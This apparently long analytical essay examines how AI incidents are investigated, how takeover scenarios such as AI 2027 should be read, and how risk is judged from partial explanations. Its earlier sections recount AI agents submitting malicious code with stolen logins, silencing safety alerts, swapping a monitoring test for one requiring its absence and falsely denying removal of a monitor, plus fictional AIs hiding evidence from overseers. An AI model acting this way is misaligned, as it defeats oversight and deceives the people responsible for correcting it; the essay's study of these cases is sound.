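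Other gaps were accidental. The agents' machines sometimes reset themselves and wiped recent activity. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to look up the time. When they tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by nine hours, which could easily make an effect appear to come before its cause.

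### Too much to read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading at 238 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than 30 years to read them all. At that speed, each of the three researchers would have finished about one transcript in six ten-hour days.

So they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using free credits worth about $400,000. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, picked out passages for the researchers to inspect and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR calls them "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents' first search for deception missed the falsified commands.

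Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

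Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

Investigators could measure this weakness by hiding transcripts with known misbehaviour among the real ones and counting how many the AI analysts find. They could also give the same transcripts to a model from another company and look at where the two models disagree. Neither method would catch every error. But a somewhat unreliable account of 1,300 transcripts is more useful than an excellent account of three, and METR is surely right that it couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI.

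### Knowing every step but not the reason

In two much smaller cases from October 2026, OpenAI reconstructed almost step by step what its agents had done (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from staff feedback on the workplace chat service Slack, and told it not to post there while it searched. Later, the program that monitors agents for misbehaviour stalled. The agent at first reasoned that the ban on posting didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them, but the first agent then changed its mind and ordered them turned off. The monitor went on recording problems, but no human received a warning.

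In the second, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to an assistant agent, it weakened that rule, asking only for monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents then took this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for monitoring with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked Astra whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it hadn't.

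ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but says it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". The agents may not have grasped why monitoring matters, so an ordinary instruction seemed to outweigh it. Or they may tend to evade this kind of monitoring in particular, and the instruction gave them an excuse. The transcript would contain the same words and actions either way. Astra's false denial doesn't settle which explanation is right, since models also give wrong accounts of things they have no apparent reason to hide.

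Much less happened in these cases than in the Hugging Face attack, but they cast more doubt on whether people can explain AI behaviour. METR's difficulties came largely from missing records and the amount of material. In these cases, a person could read the relevant passages in an afternoon and still not learn why the AI acted as it did.

### Running the same moment again

With a saved model and a complete transcript, OpenAI can rerun an agent from the moment of its decision, which no investigator can do with a human suspect. It can load the first agent's transcript up to the point where the agent reconsidered the alerts, let the model continue 100 times, and count how often it silences them. It can then delete the instruction not to post on Slack and run the model another 100 times from the same point.

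Suppose the agent silences the alerts in 30 runs with the instruction and in 2 without it. The instruction clearly makes silencing more likely. About 2 of every 30 cases with the instruction would have happened anyway, so there is roughly a 93% chance (28 in 30) that the original incident would not have happened without it. This assumes that the instruction never stops the agent from silencing alerts it would otherwise have silenced.

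According to Zorz, OpenAI plans to resample the agents' behaviour in this way and to examine the models' internal activity. It also plans paired evaluations, which compare a model's behaviour in two closely matched situations. For example, the component in the agent's way could be a safety monitor in one version and a harmless usage counter in the other. If agents remove both equally often, they are probably just taking instructions too far. If they mostly remove the monitor, the problem is more serious.

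Reruns work less well for rare behaviour, because models' outputs are partly random. Apollo found a rate of 17 in 10,000 for Astra's falsified data labels. At that rate, an investigator would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. To test whether removing a suspected cause halves the rate, they would need nearly 28,000 runs with the cause and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

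The surroundings also have to stay the same. Investigators can play back the replies an agent originally received from its tools, but only until the agent sends a different command. After that, they have to reconstruct what the reply would have been. For an agent in the Hugging Face attack, they would need replies from hundreds of other agents and from Hugging Face's servers as they were before the company shut the agents out. They could build a simulation, but models sometimes recognise tests and behave better in them.

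METR couldn't even rerun the main model involved in the attack, a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. The precaution was understandable, since the model had just attacked another company, but it removed the best way to test what had caused the attack.

### Five outages in a week

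When many organisations are involved, investigators may not agree on whether there was one incident or several. Within about a week in mid-November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the US government saw "zero" indication that the failures were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade.

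Coincidence is more plausible than it may seem. If major outages happen independently, at an average of one a week, about one year in six will contain a week with five or more. If the average is one every two weeks, only about one year in a hundred will. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a major outage, and people probably use a looser definition when several have just been in the news.

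AI may still have contributed. AI tools are finding security flaws quickly, and organisations are rushing to fix them before hackers can use them. Grantham-Philips and colleagues point out that these hurried fixes can also cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

If AI tools found many more software flaws, the urgent fixes that followed would make outages more common, but the outages would be unconnected to one another. Engineers at each organisation could trace their own outage to a faulty update and never have reason to mention AI. To find AI's contribution, investigators would have to compare the number of urgent fixes, and the share that went wrong, before and after AI tools began finding so many flaws. Even then, they could only estimate how many outages AI had added, and they might be unable to say which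 ones.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Investigators of this "flash crash" had excellent records. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best prices on offer for over 7,800 securities for every millisecond of the day.

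Staff of the commission and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official account at the end of September. It centred on an investor who had used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the stock market. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the program try to sell faster.

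Readers drew opposite conclusions from the SEC-CFTC report on the flash crash. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, took it to confirm that there was "no one culprit". He pointed out in *Crash Cart* that bad news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and that buyers were already scarce. A columnist in WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* was disappointed that regulators had traced the whole crash to a single trade. The two didn't necessarily disagree about the facts. If the crash needed both a nervous market and a huge sale, nobody can determine from the records which one to call the cause.

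Other disputes were about the facts. CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, replied that the investor had sold more than half of the contracts while the market was recovering. In 2017, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues published a study of the futures trades on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell, which suggests that these traders did not set off the crash, although they may have made it worse.

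In 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. The official report hadn't mentioned him. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but his plea didn't establish how much the orders had contributed to the crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the trading data and concluded that his orders were unlikely to have caused it.

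Better data might have narrowed some of these disagreements, but nobody can rerun 6 May without the 75,000 contracts or without Sarao's orders. Researchers can simulate a market, but they have to decide how the simulated traders will react to falling prices, which is a large part of what they want to find out. Large groups of interacting AI agents pose a milder version of this problem, because investigators can run the agents again.

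### Which gaps could better records fill?

Several of the problems METR faced had ordinary remedies. OpenAI could record the time of every action, keep the logs where agents can't alter them, and save a copy before a machine resets. It could also keep the model available to investigators in a sealed environment. Lifting the restrictions on dates and questions would be even easier, since that requires only permission. Organisations that install urgent fixes could record whether an AI tool found the flaw, which would make it much easier to measure AI's part in later outages.

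However, more records would be harder to manage. METR already had far more material than it could read, and a fuller set would have made it depend more on AI analysts. Better indexes and summaries would help, but a person or an AI has to decide what to leave out of a summary, and one of METR's main complaints was that its AI analysts judged this badly.

For the October cases, OpenAI needs experiments more than records. Even if reruns showed that the Slack instruction made the difference, OpenAI would still want to know why its training had produced a model that gives such an instruction priority over safety alerts. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspected part of its training, which is far more expensive than rerunning a conversation. Researchers could do this with small models, but would then have to show that the large one had learned the behaviour in the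 same way.

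## What can scenarios about advanced AI tell us?

A scenario describes a sequence of future events to explore or illustrate, not necessarily to predict. Whoever writes one has to make up the causal story, whereas investigators of a past incident can work from its records. Readers tend to want a concrete scenario. If a forecaster claims that an AI system could take control of the company that built it, they ask how, and a story with dates, meetings and a plan seems to answer them.

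No author can write out a plan better than the best one they can think of, which is why Vernor Vinge had trouble writing a superhuman character. Novelists can partly compensate by spending a month working out what a character thinks of in a second, by asking experts for help, or by cheating and arranging the fictional world so that the character's plan succeeds. Time and expert help can make up for a difference in speed or knowledge, but they can't supply an idea that would never occur to any of the people involved. If an AI is much more capable than people, the plan they write for it in a story is therefore probably worse than the one it would use.

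Readers may mistake the story for the forecast and think that a hole in the plot refutes the forecast or that a gripping plot confirms it. They may also treat the lack of a convincing story as evidence of safety, which makes sense only if people could have thought of most of the important ways AI could cause harm.

### The probability of a story and of its ending

A scenario can be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole scenario comes true is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

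A scenario's ending may be much more likely than the exact events leading to it, because another method may work when a step fails. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening as written. The chance that all ten do is about 11%. But if another method works 80% of the time when a step fails, each step's chance of success rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 96%, and the chance of reaching the ending is about 66%.

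Entire routes can also be alternatives. If there are 20 independent routes to a disaster and each has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even though a critic could correctly call each route far-fetched. But if all the routes depend on the same condition, such as an AI secretly pursuing a long-term goal, and all occur whenever it is met, the chance is only 5%, however many routes there are.

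Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose all 20 routes depend on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true and, if it is true, each route independently has a 10% chance of occurring. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one occurring is now 44%. If the shared assumption has only a 10% chance of being true, and each route then has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one falls to about 10%. Anyone who argues from the number of routes therefore needs to say what the routes have in common.

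*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from April 2023, makes this kind of argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. It describes AI disaster as "disjunctive", meaning that many different paths lead there. It also quotes a listener's explanation of why Yudkowsky and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel talked past each other in an interview. In the listener's view, Patel thought of human extinction as a chain of events in which any broken link would save humanity, while Yudkowsky thought of survival as the chain, so that any broken link would mean extinction.

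The essay concedes that this argument is not conclusive, since people sometimes succeed at things that require many steps to go right. NASA, for instance, has a high success rate for rocket launches. Almost any outcome can be described as a chain of steps or as a set of alternatives, but the description doesn't establish the probabilities or how they depend on each other.

In an exchange quoted in the same essay, Aryeh Englander asks Yudkowsky why he doesn't lower his estimate to allow for the chance that more optimistic people have a better model. Yudkowsky replies that every hard problem has optimists, so their presence is no evidence that this one is easy. He is right, but Englander is asking about the possibility that the optimists' arguments show the assumption behind all the routes to be doubtful.

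### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a statement can't make it more probable, because whenever the longer statement is true, the shorter one is true too. People often judge otherwise, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 paper, they described giving 142 students a sketch of Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students were asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second description, even though anyone who fits it also fits the first.

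Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this problem and is closer to AI scenarios. In 1982, they asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group gave a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average chance of 0.14%. The other group gave a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations an average chance of 0.47%.

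The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine. This is how a vivid scenario misleads. But the forecasters who read the shorter statement may have been wrong too, because they had to think of causes themselves and may have overlooked some. Someone who finds a detailed story surprisingly plausible should consider raising their estimate for the ending, but they shouldn't rate the whole story as more likely than the ending alone.

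In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a branch for "all other problems", and asked how often each would be to blame. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a version without several of the main branches. They should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems" to cover the missing causes, but they attributed only about 14%. People who can't think of a way for AI to cause a disaster may also be underestimating the causes they haven't thought of, and they have no complete list to check.

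### A lower bound

Yudkowsky's best-known story, in *AGI Ruin* (published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), describes one way a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone. The plan relies on a technology that nobody has built. He calls the story his "lower-bound model", meant to show only that at least one route exists.

If a person can think of a plan that would work, an AI that plans better and has the same means can do at least as well. It would use a different plan only if that plan served its purposes better. A scenario therefore has to be feasible but doesn't have to be likely. Similarly, an amateur can prove that White is winning a chess game by finding a forced checkmate, even if a grandmaster would have found a quicker one.

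A lower-bound story is meant to show that an AI has at least one route to an outcome. If the plan in the story would fail, the story no longer shows this. Another route might still exist, just as White may still be able to win when an amateur's proposed checkmate is mistaken. The objection that a real AI would do something cleverer doesn't weaken the story, because the story only has to show one route that works.

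Nobody can yet check Yudkowsky's plan from beginning to end, the way anyone can check a checkmate on a board. He relies on engineering analyses of what should be physically possible. He also recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes, and says he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2. That addresses one objection, but doubts remain about whether the technology could be built and made to work the first time. For now, the story is better described as a proposed lower bound on what an AI could do than an established one. Even if it were established, it would not show whether an AI would want to carry out such a plan.

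### One story out of many

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a longer story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about an AI called Sable. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they say they chose its opening because "it's plausible and easy to write". They warn that every detail of a story about the future is a chance for it to be wrong. They set the story in the near future because that is easier to write about, not because they are sure that such events will happen soon.

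They also list three other ways the story could have begun. Researchers might make a breakthrough in how AI systems learn or remember. Progress might stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually, with people patching each problem as it appears, until AI systems acting together could push humanity aside.

Their forecast depends on almost all of these paths leading to the same outcome. They acknowledge that one story can't show this, and suggest that ten or a hundred would be more convincing. But an optimist could write a hundred stories with happy endings. Even a hundred stories would add little if the same people wrote them all with the same assumptions about what AI systems will want, because a mistake in those assumptions could make them all wrong.

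Yudkowsky and Soares encourage doubters to try writing a scenario themselves. In their experience, optimistic stories make AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. People disagree about both points, so the exercise is more useful for exposing assumptions than for deciding between them. They say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of their book, not on the details of their own story.

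### A gradual loss of understanding

In the first part of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, while what they can measure gradually diverges from what they want. He thought failure would probably not take the form of one malicious AI seizing power by surprise.

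For instance, police forces might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime but eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might believe that their money was doing good because their AI advisers had become skilled at persuading them of it. Each system would score well, while people understood less and less of what was happening and had less influence over it. In the second part, some AI systems have learned to seek influence because doing so helped them in training, and a crisis could cause many of them to fail at once.

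Christiano largely avoids having to describe a plan too clever for him to think of, because most of the steps in his scenario don't require one. People in the scenario lose control partly because they can no longer follow what is causing what. However, he gives few dates or numbers, so his account is harder to test than one that names a year.

The essay's slow pace is also a poor guide to what Christiano expects now. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano has predicted very rapid progress soon and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

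### A scenario that tries to be accurate

Some scenarios aim to predict as well as illustrate. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe the next few years almost month by month and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". They wrote each period in turn until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people.

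In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research during 2027. When signs appear that its AI, Agent-4, is working against the company, an oversight committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the race continues and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely year for AGI, but they didn't think AGI was more likely than not to arrive by then. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that the team's medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years a 10% chance has 2027 as the most likely year, but doesn't reach even odds until the end of 2030. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing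 AI 2027* thinking of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so he expected slower progress.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors tried to state what they thought most likely about the big questions, such as timing and government involvement. They then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they chose a specific set of goals for the AI, but he recalls giving that choice only about a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

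Lifland also points out that a scenario containing only the most likely events would be unrealistic. If there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary, the best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens. But over three years, there is about a 67% chance of at least one such event, and a story made up of monthly best guesses would contain none. He thinks the authors should probably have included more strange events, although critics would then have had more unlikely details to attack.

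The hardest part of AI 2027 to write was October 2027, when the AI systems become more capable than the best humans in most fields. AI 2027 compares guessing the strategy of such systems to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. It still describes their strategy in detail, because its authors think the project would lose much of its value if they simply stated that the AI would find a way to win.

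One method AI 2027 uses is to write the superhuman parts at a human level. A later system, Agent-5, gains influence through ordinary office politics and lobbying, and the scenario doesn't assume that it could talk anyone into anything. AI 2027 argues that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. This lower bound is easier to check than Yudkowsky's, since people know what lobbyists can do.

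The authors are also not strongly attached to the story's final steps. Lifland told AXRP that he considers the outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned AI systems run everything and everyone defers to them, and that the AI's method in the story is just one they posited.

The authors also tried for a while to write a happier ending that would work even if solving alignment took longer than a few months, but couldn't find a version that seemed realistic. This is evidence that their assumptions are hard to combine with a long delay. It is weaker evidence about the world, because other people might make different assumptions about politics.

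### How AI 2027 has fared

A scenario with numerical predictions can be compared with what happens. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the things it could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted, or 75% when averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories. It judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

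| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI agents would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's yearly revenue would reach about $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company's value would reach $500 billion in June | OpenAI's was $500 billion in October |
| The leading company would be 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead among US companies was 0–2 months |

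The forecasts for later years shifted much more. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's earlier model had. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines only slightly. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

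If that is right, AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

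The comparison depends heavily on one estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

Within a year, the same scenario looked several years too fast and then a little too slow. People who dismissed it after the December forecast had reasonable evidence, but they would have been wrong to rule out its pace. Other forecasters did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it, especially those of superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events. The conjunction fallacy is a reason to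 doubt that every detail of a story will come true, but not a reason to expect slower progress than the story describes.

The good results so far support only part of *AI 2027*. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, it depends on AI accelerating its own development, which the authors thought could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than they described. A correct revenue forecast is evidence that they understood the AI business in 2025, but it is very little evidence about whether the scenario's Agent-4 would deceive its makers.

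### What the stories leave out

Critics complain that many accounts of AI takeover are superficial and pass over practical obstacles. Research needs experiments, instruments and materials as well as intelligence. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and chip factories take years to build. An AI that tried to do something similar in secret would also need specialised staff and equipment. Governments could freeze its money, and the AI might be poor at inspiring the loyalty that human leaders depend on.

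These objections are strong against a story in which an AI goes from an internet connection to a decisive weapon in a few weeks. Defenders of such stories reply that a more intelligent researcher needs fewer experiments, because it chooses them better and learns more from each, and that an AI needs only one technology that it can develop quickly. In the discussion under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a commenter argues that AI could propose thousands of new superconductors but would still have to make and test them. The reply is that much remains to be learned from existing data, although experiments might delay a disaster by some months.

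Nobody knows how far intelligence can replace experiments, and the answer surely varies by field. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes from existing data, but those data took decades of laboratory work to produce, and no comparable data exist for most problems. If an engineer asks where the parts would come from, it isn't enough to reply that a superintelligence would find a way.

*AI 2027* answers the objection differently. Its AI systems build openly instead of hiding a factory. Once people trust them, governments set up special economic zones with little red tape, investors put in trillions of dollars, and displaced workers help build what the AI systems design. *AI 2027* compares this to the conversion of car factories during the Second World War, and notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The AI systems wait until 2030 to act because they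 are in no hurry.

This version of the story removes most of the physical obstacles but adds social ones. Governments, companies and the public would have to keep handing over control for more than two years. A critic should ask what might make them stop, because showing that an AI couldn't build a secret factory doesn't refute this version.

### Routes that are easy to narrate

Authors tend to choose routes that make a good story, with a few characters, clear motives and a moment of decision. A theft, a committee vote or a secret plan is much easier to turn into a story than a million small decisions by thousands of companies, each decision slightly worse than it would have been without AI.

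This bias has already produced a measurable error. *AI 2027* invented a company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and put it three to nine months ahead of its rivals, which gave the story a clear protagonist. The real lead was at most two months. One reader of the scenario's self-assessment added that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because different companies led in different areas. A decision by one company's committee matters less when several rivals are about to reach the same point.

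Convenience also affected the date. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team started writing and had moved later by the time they published. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so the team made few changes. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but a reader couldn't tell from the story how much of its timing came from evidence and how much from avoiding a rewrite.

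Real events are often too odd to be believable in fiction. A scenario writer who had invented the Hugging Face attack in 2025, with hundreds of AI agents trying to fool a check that didn't exist, would have had to explain why anyone should believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the future to be full of details this odd, so they call the story in their book "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They compare the task to describing social media and obesity to someone in 1925, when most people had never listened to a radio or seen a refrigerator.

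This bias affects gradual routes most. Mowshowitz thinks people's ability to change course would probably disappear bit by bit, not at one identifiable moment, although he still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return. If authors leave such routes out because they are dull, readers will watch for a dramatic event and may ignore slower changes that matter more.

Forecasters can check how much a scenario depends on its plot by writing the same forecast several times, with different mechanisms and no central character. They can also ask critics to choose which step fails, and then continue the scenario from there. If they can reach the same ending only by inventing a new coincidence each time, the ending depends on the plot more than they thought.

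### Rewriting a passage

A scenario is more useful if it marks which parts the author would defend. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 within the company in November 2027, after the committee has voted to continue. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. It quickly produces impressive prototypes to show what it could do with more freedom. The committee, worried about a Chinese rival a few months behind, gives it more freedom and leaves in place a monitoring system that Agent-5 largely designed.

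The passage could be rewritten as follows. The percentages are invented to show the form.

- **Predicted:** Suppose a company has an AI that does research better than its best staff, and a rival is less than six months behind. Within a year, the company will let the AI make most research and security decisions without a person approving each one (70%). If the AI has goals that conflict with the company's, it will withhold evidence that would lead people to restrict it (60%).
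- **Illustrative:** The AI might win people over with prototypes, and a committee might vote to trust it. The committee, the prototypes and the month could all be different without affecting the forecast.
- **Unspecified:** The forecast leaves open how the AI would hide the evidence. It assumes only that the AI is at least as good at office politics as a competent lobbyist who can read the company's internal messages.

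The first prediction would be wrong if a company in that position still required human approval for most such decisions a year later. Earlier signs should appear in how often staff overrule their AI systems and how long they spend on each decision, which companies could publish. Companies could also plant bad recommendations among the real ones and count how many the staff catch. Staff who overrule the AI less often because its advice has improved should still catch the planted errors, so if they catch fewer and fewer, they are handing over control without checking.

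None of this would show whether an AI was hiding anything, because people would also come to rely on an honest and capable system. To test the second prediction, researchers could let an AI discover a serious fault in itself in some trials and an equally serious fault in an unrelated program in others. If it reported 95 of 100 faults in the unrelated program but only 60 of 100 in itself, that would support the prediction. Equal rates would count against the prediction, though less so if the AI could tell it was being tested.

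The rewritten passage is much duller than the original, which matters because Lifland thinks the story format led many people to read the scenario and take the subject more seriously. But authors could keep the story and put the markings in the margin, where *AI 2027* already has a panel of changing numbers.

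## Can risk be judged from a partial explanation?

A company has to decide whether to release its new AI model long before anyone could explain everything the model does. A forecast like the rewritten passage from *AI 2027* puts a probability on a danger, but the company still needs evidence for that probability. Doctors and nuclear engineers have faced the same difficulty for decades.

### Trials without a mechanism

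Drug regulators approve medicines mainly on trial results and don't require an explanation of how a drug works. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it steadies mood. Doctors do know that the toxic dose is not far above the useful one and that the kidneys remove lithium from the body, so they test patients' blood regularly and warn them about dehydration. This partial explanation accounts for one serious danger of the drug but not for its benefit.

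Trials can put an upper bound on a risk without any explanation of the behaviour. Suppose a harm has the same probability *p* in every trial, and *n* independent trials pass without it. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use about 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which they call the rule of three.

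If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. AI companies can run far more trials than drug companies, but their models also get far more use. A model that passed three million tests could still fail 1,000 times in a billion requests.

The bound also depends on how the testers chose their trials. If they write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times, they have 3,000 prompts but perhaps little more than 30 independent trials, so the bound is nearer 10% than 0.1%. The trials also have to resemble real use, and somebody has to notice any failures. Doctors running a drug trial can count deaths reliably, but people grading an AI's legal advice may miss a clause that would seriously harm the client.

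### A list of accidents that nobody can complete

Nuclear engineers couldn't rely on trials, because they had few reactors and couldn't risk a serious accident. By 1975, US commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting their fuel. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors the country expected by 1980, that rate would mean three meltdowns every two years.

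A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a much lower figure by working out how meltdowns could happen. The team's *Reactor Safety Study* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975) describes its two main tools. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one of those systems and works back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had data on how often pumps and valves fail, so they could estimate the probability of accidents that had never happened. The team added up the probabilities of the sequences that led to melted fuel and got about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, about 300 times lower than the operating record alone could support.

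The total left out any sequence that nobody had thought of. The team admitted that it could not prove its list was complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed anything large. It had identified every significant source of radioactivity in the plants, it knew that a large release could happen only if the fuel melted, and it understood the physics of melting. So even an unforeseen accident would have to pass through a stage that the engineers had studied.

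The commission later asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called it "conceptually impossible" to make such trees mathematically complete. They thought engineers should instead show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They were not convinced that Rasmussen's team had done so for fires, earthquakes and accidents that people start. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others.

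Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were sure that the stated margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. They disagreed about how much the missing sequences might matter. Some thought these would raise the risk by a small multiple at most. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could use the method to show, with high confidence, that the risk was well below the limit set by experience, so in effect he doubted the factor of 300. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, took the opposite view. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

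In a January 1979 policy statement, the commission said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a small loss of cooling water. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks mattered more than people had thought, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this. The team's partial explanation had correctly identified a danger, even though its overall risk figure could not be trusted.

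About 40 years later, in the NRC's own history of the study, Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis panel, judged that Rasmussen's team had captured all the important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". US commercial reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, with one core melt. At the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in 4,000 reactor-years is about 18%. The estimate is therefore not refuted, although a rate several times higher would fit the record better.

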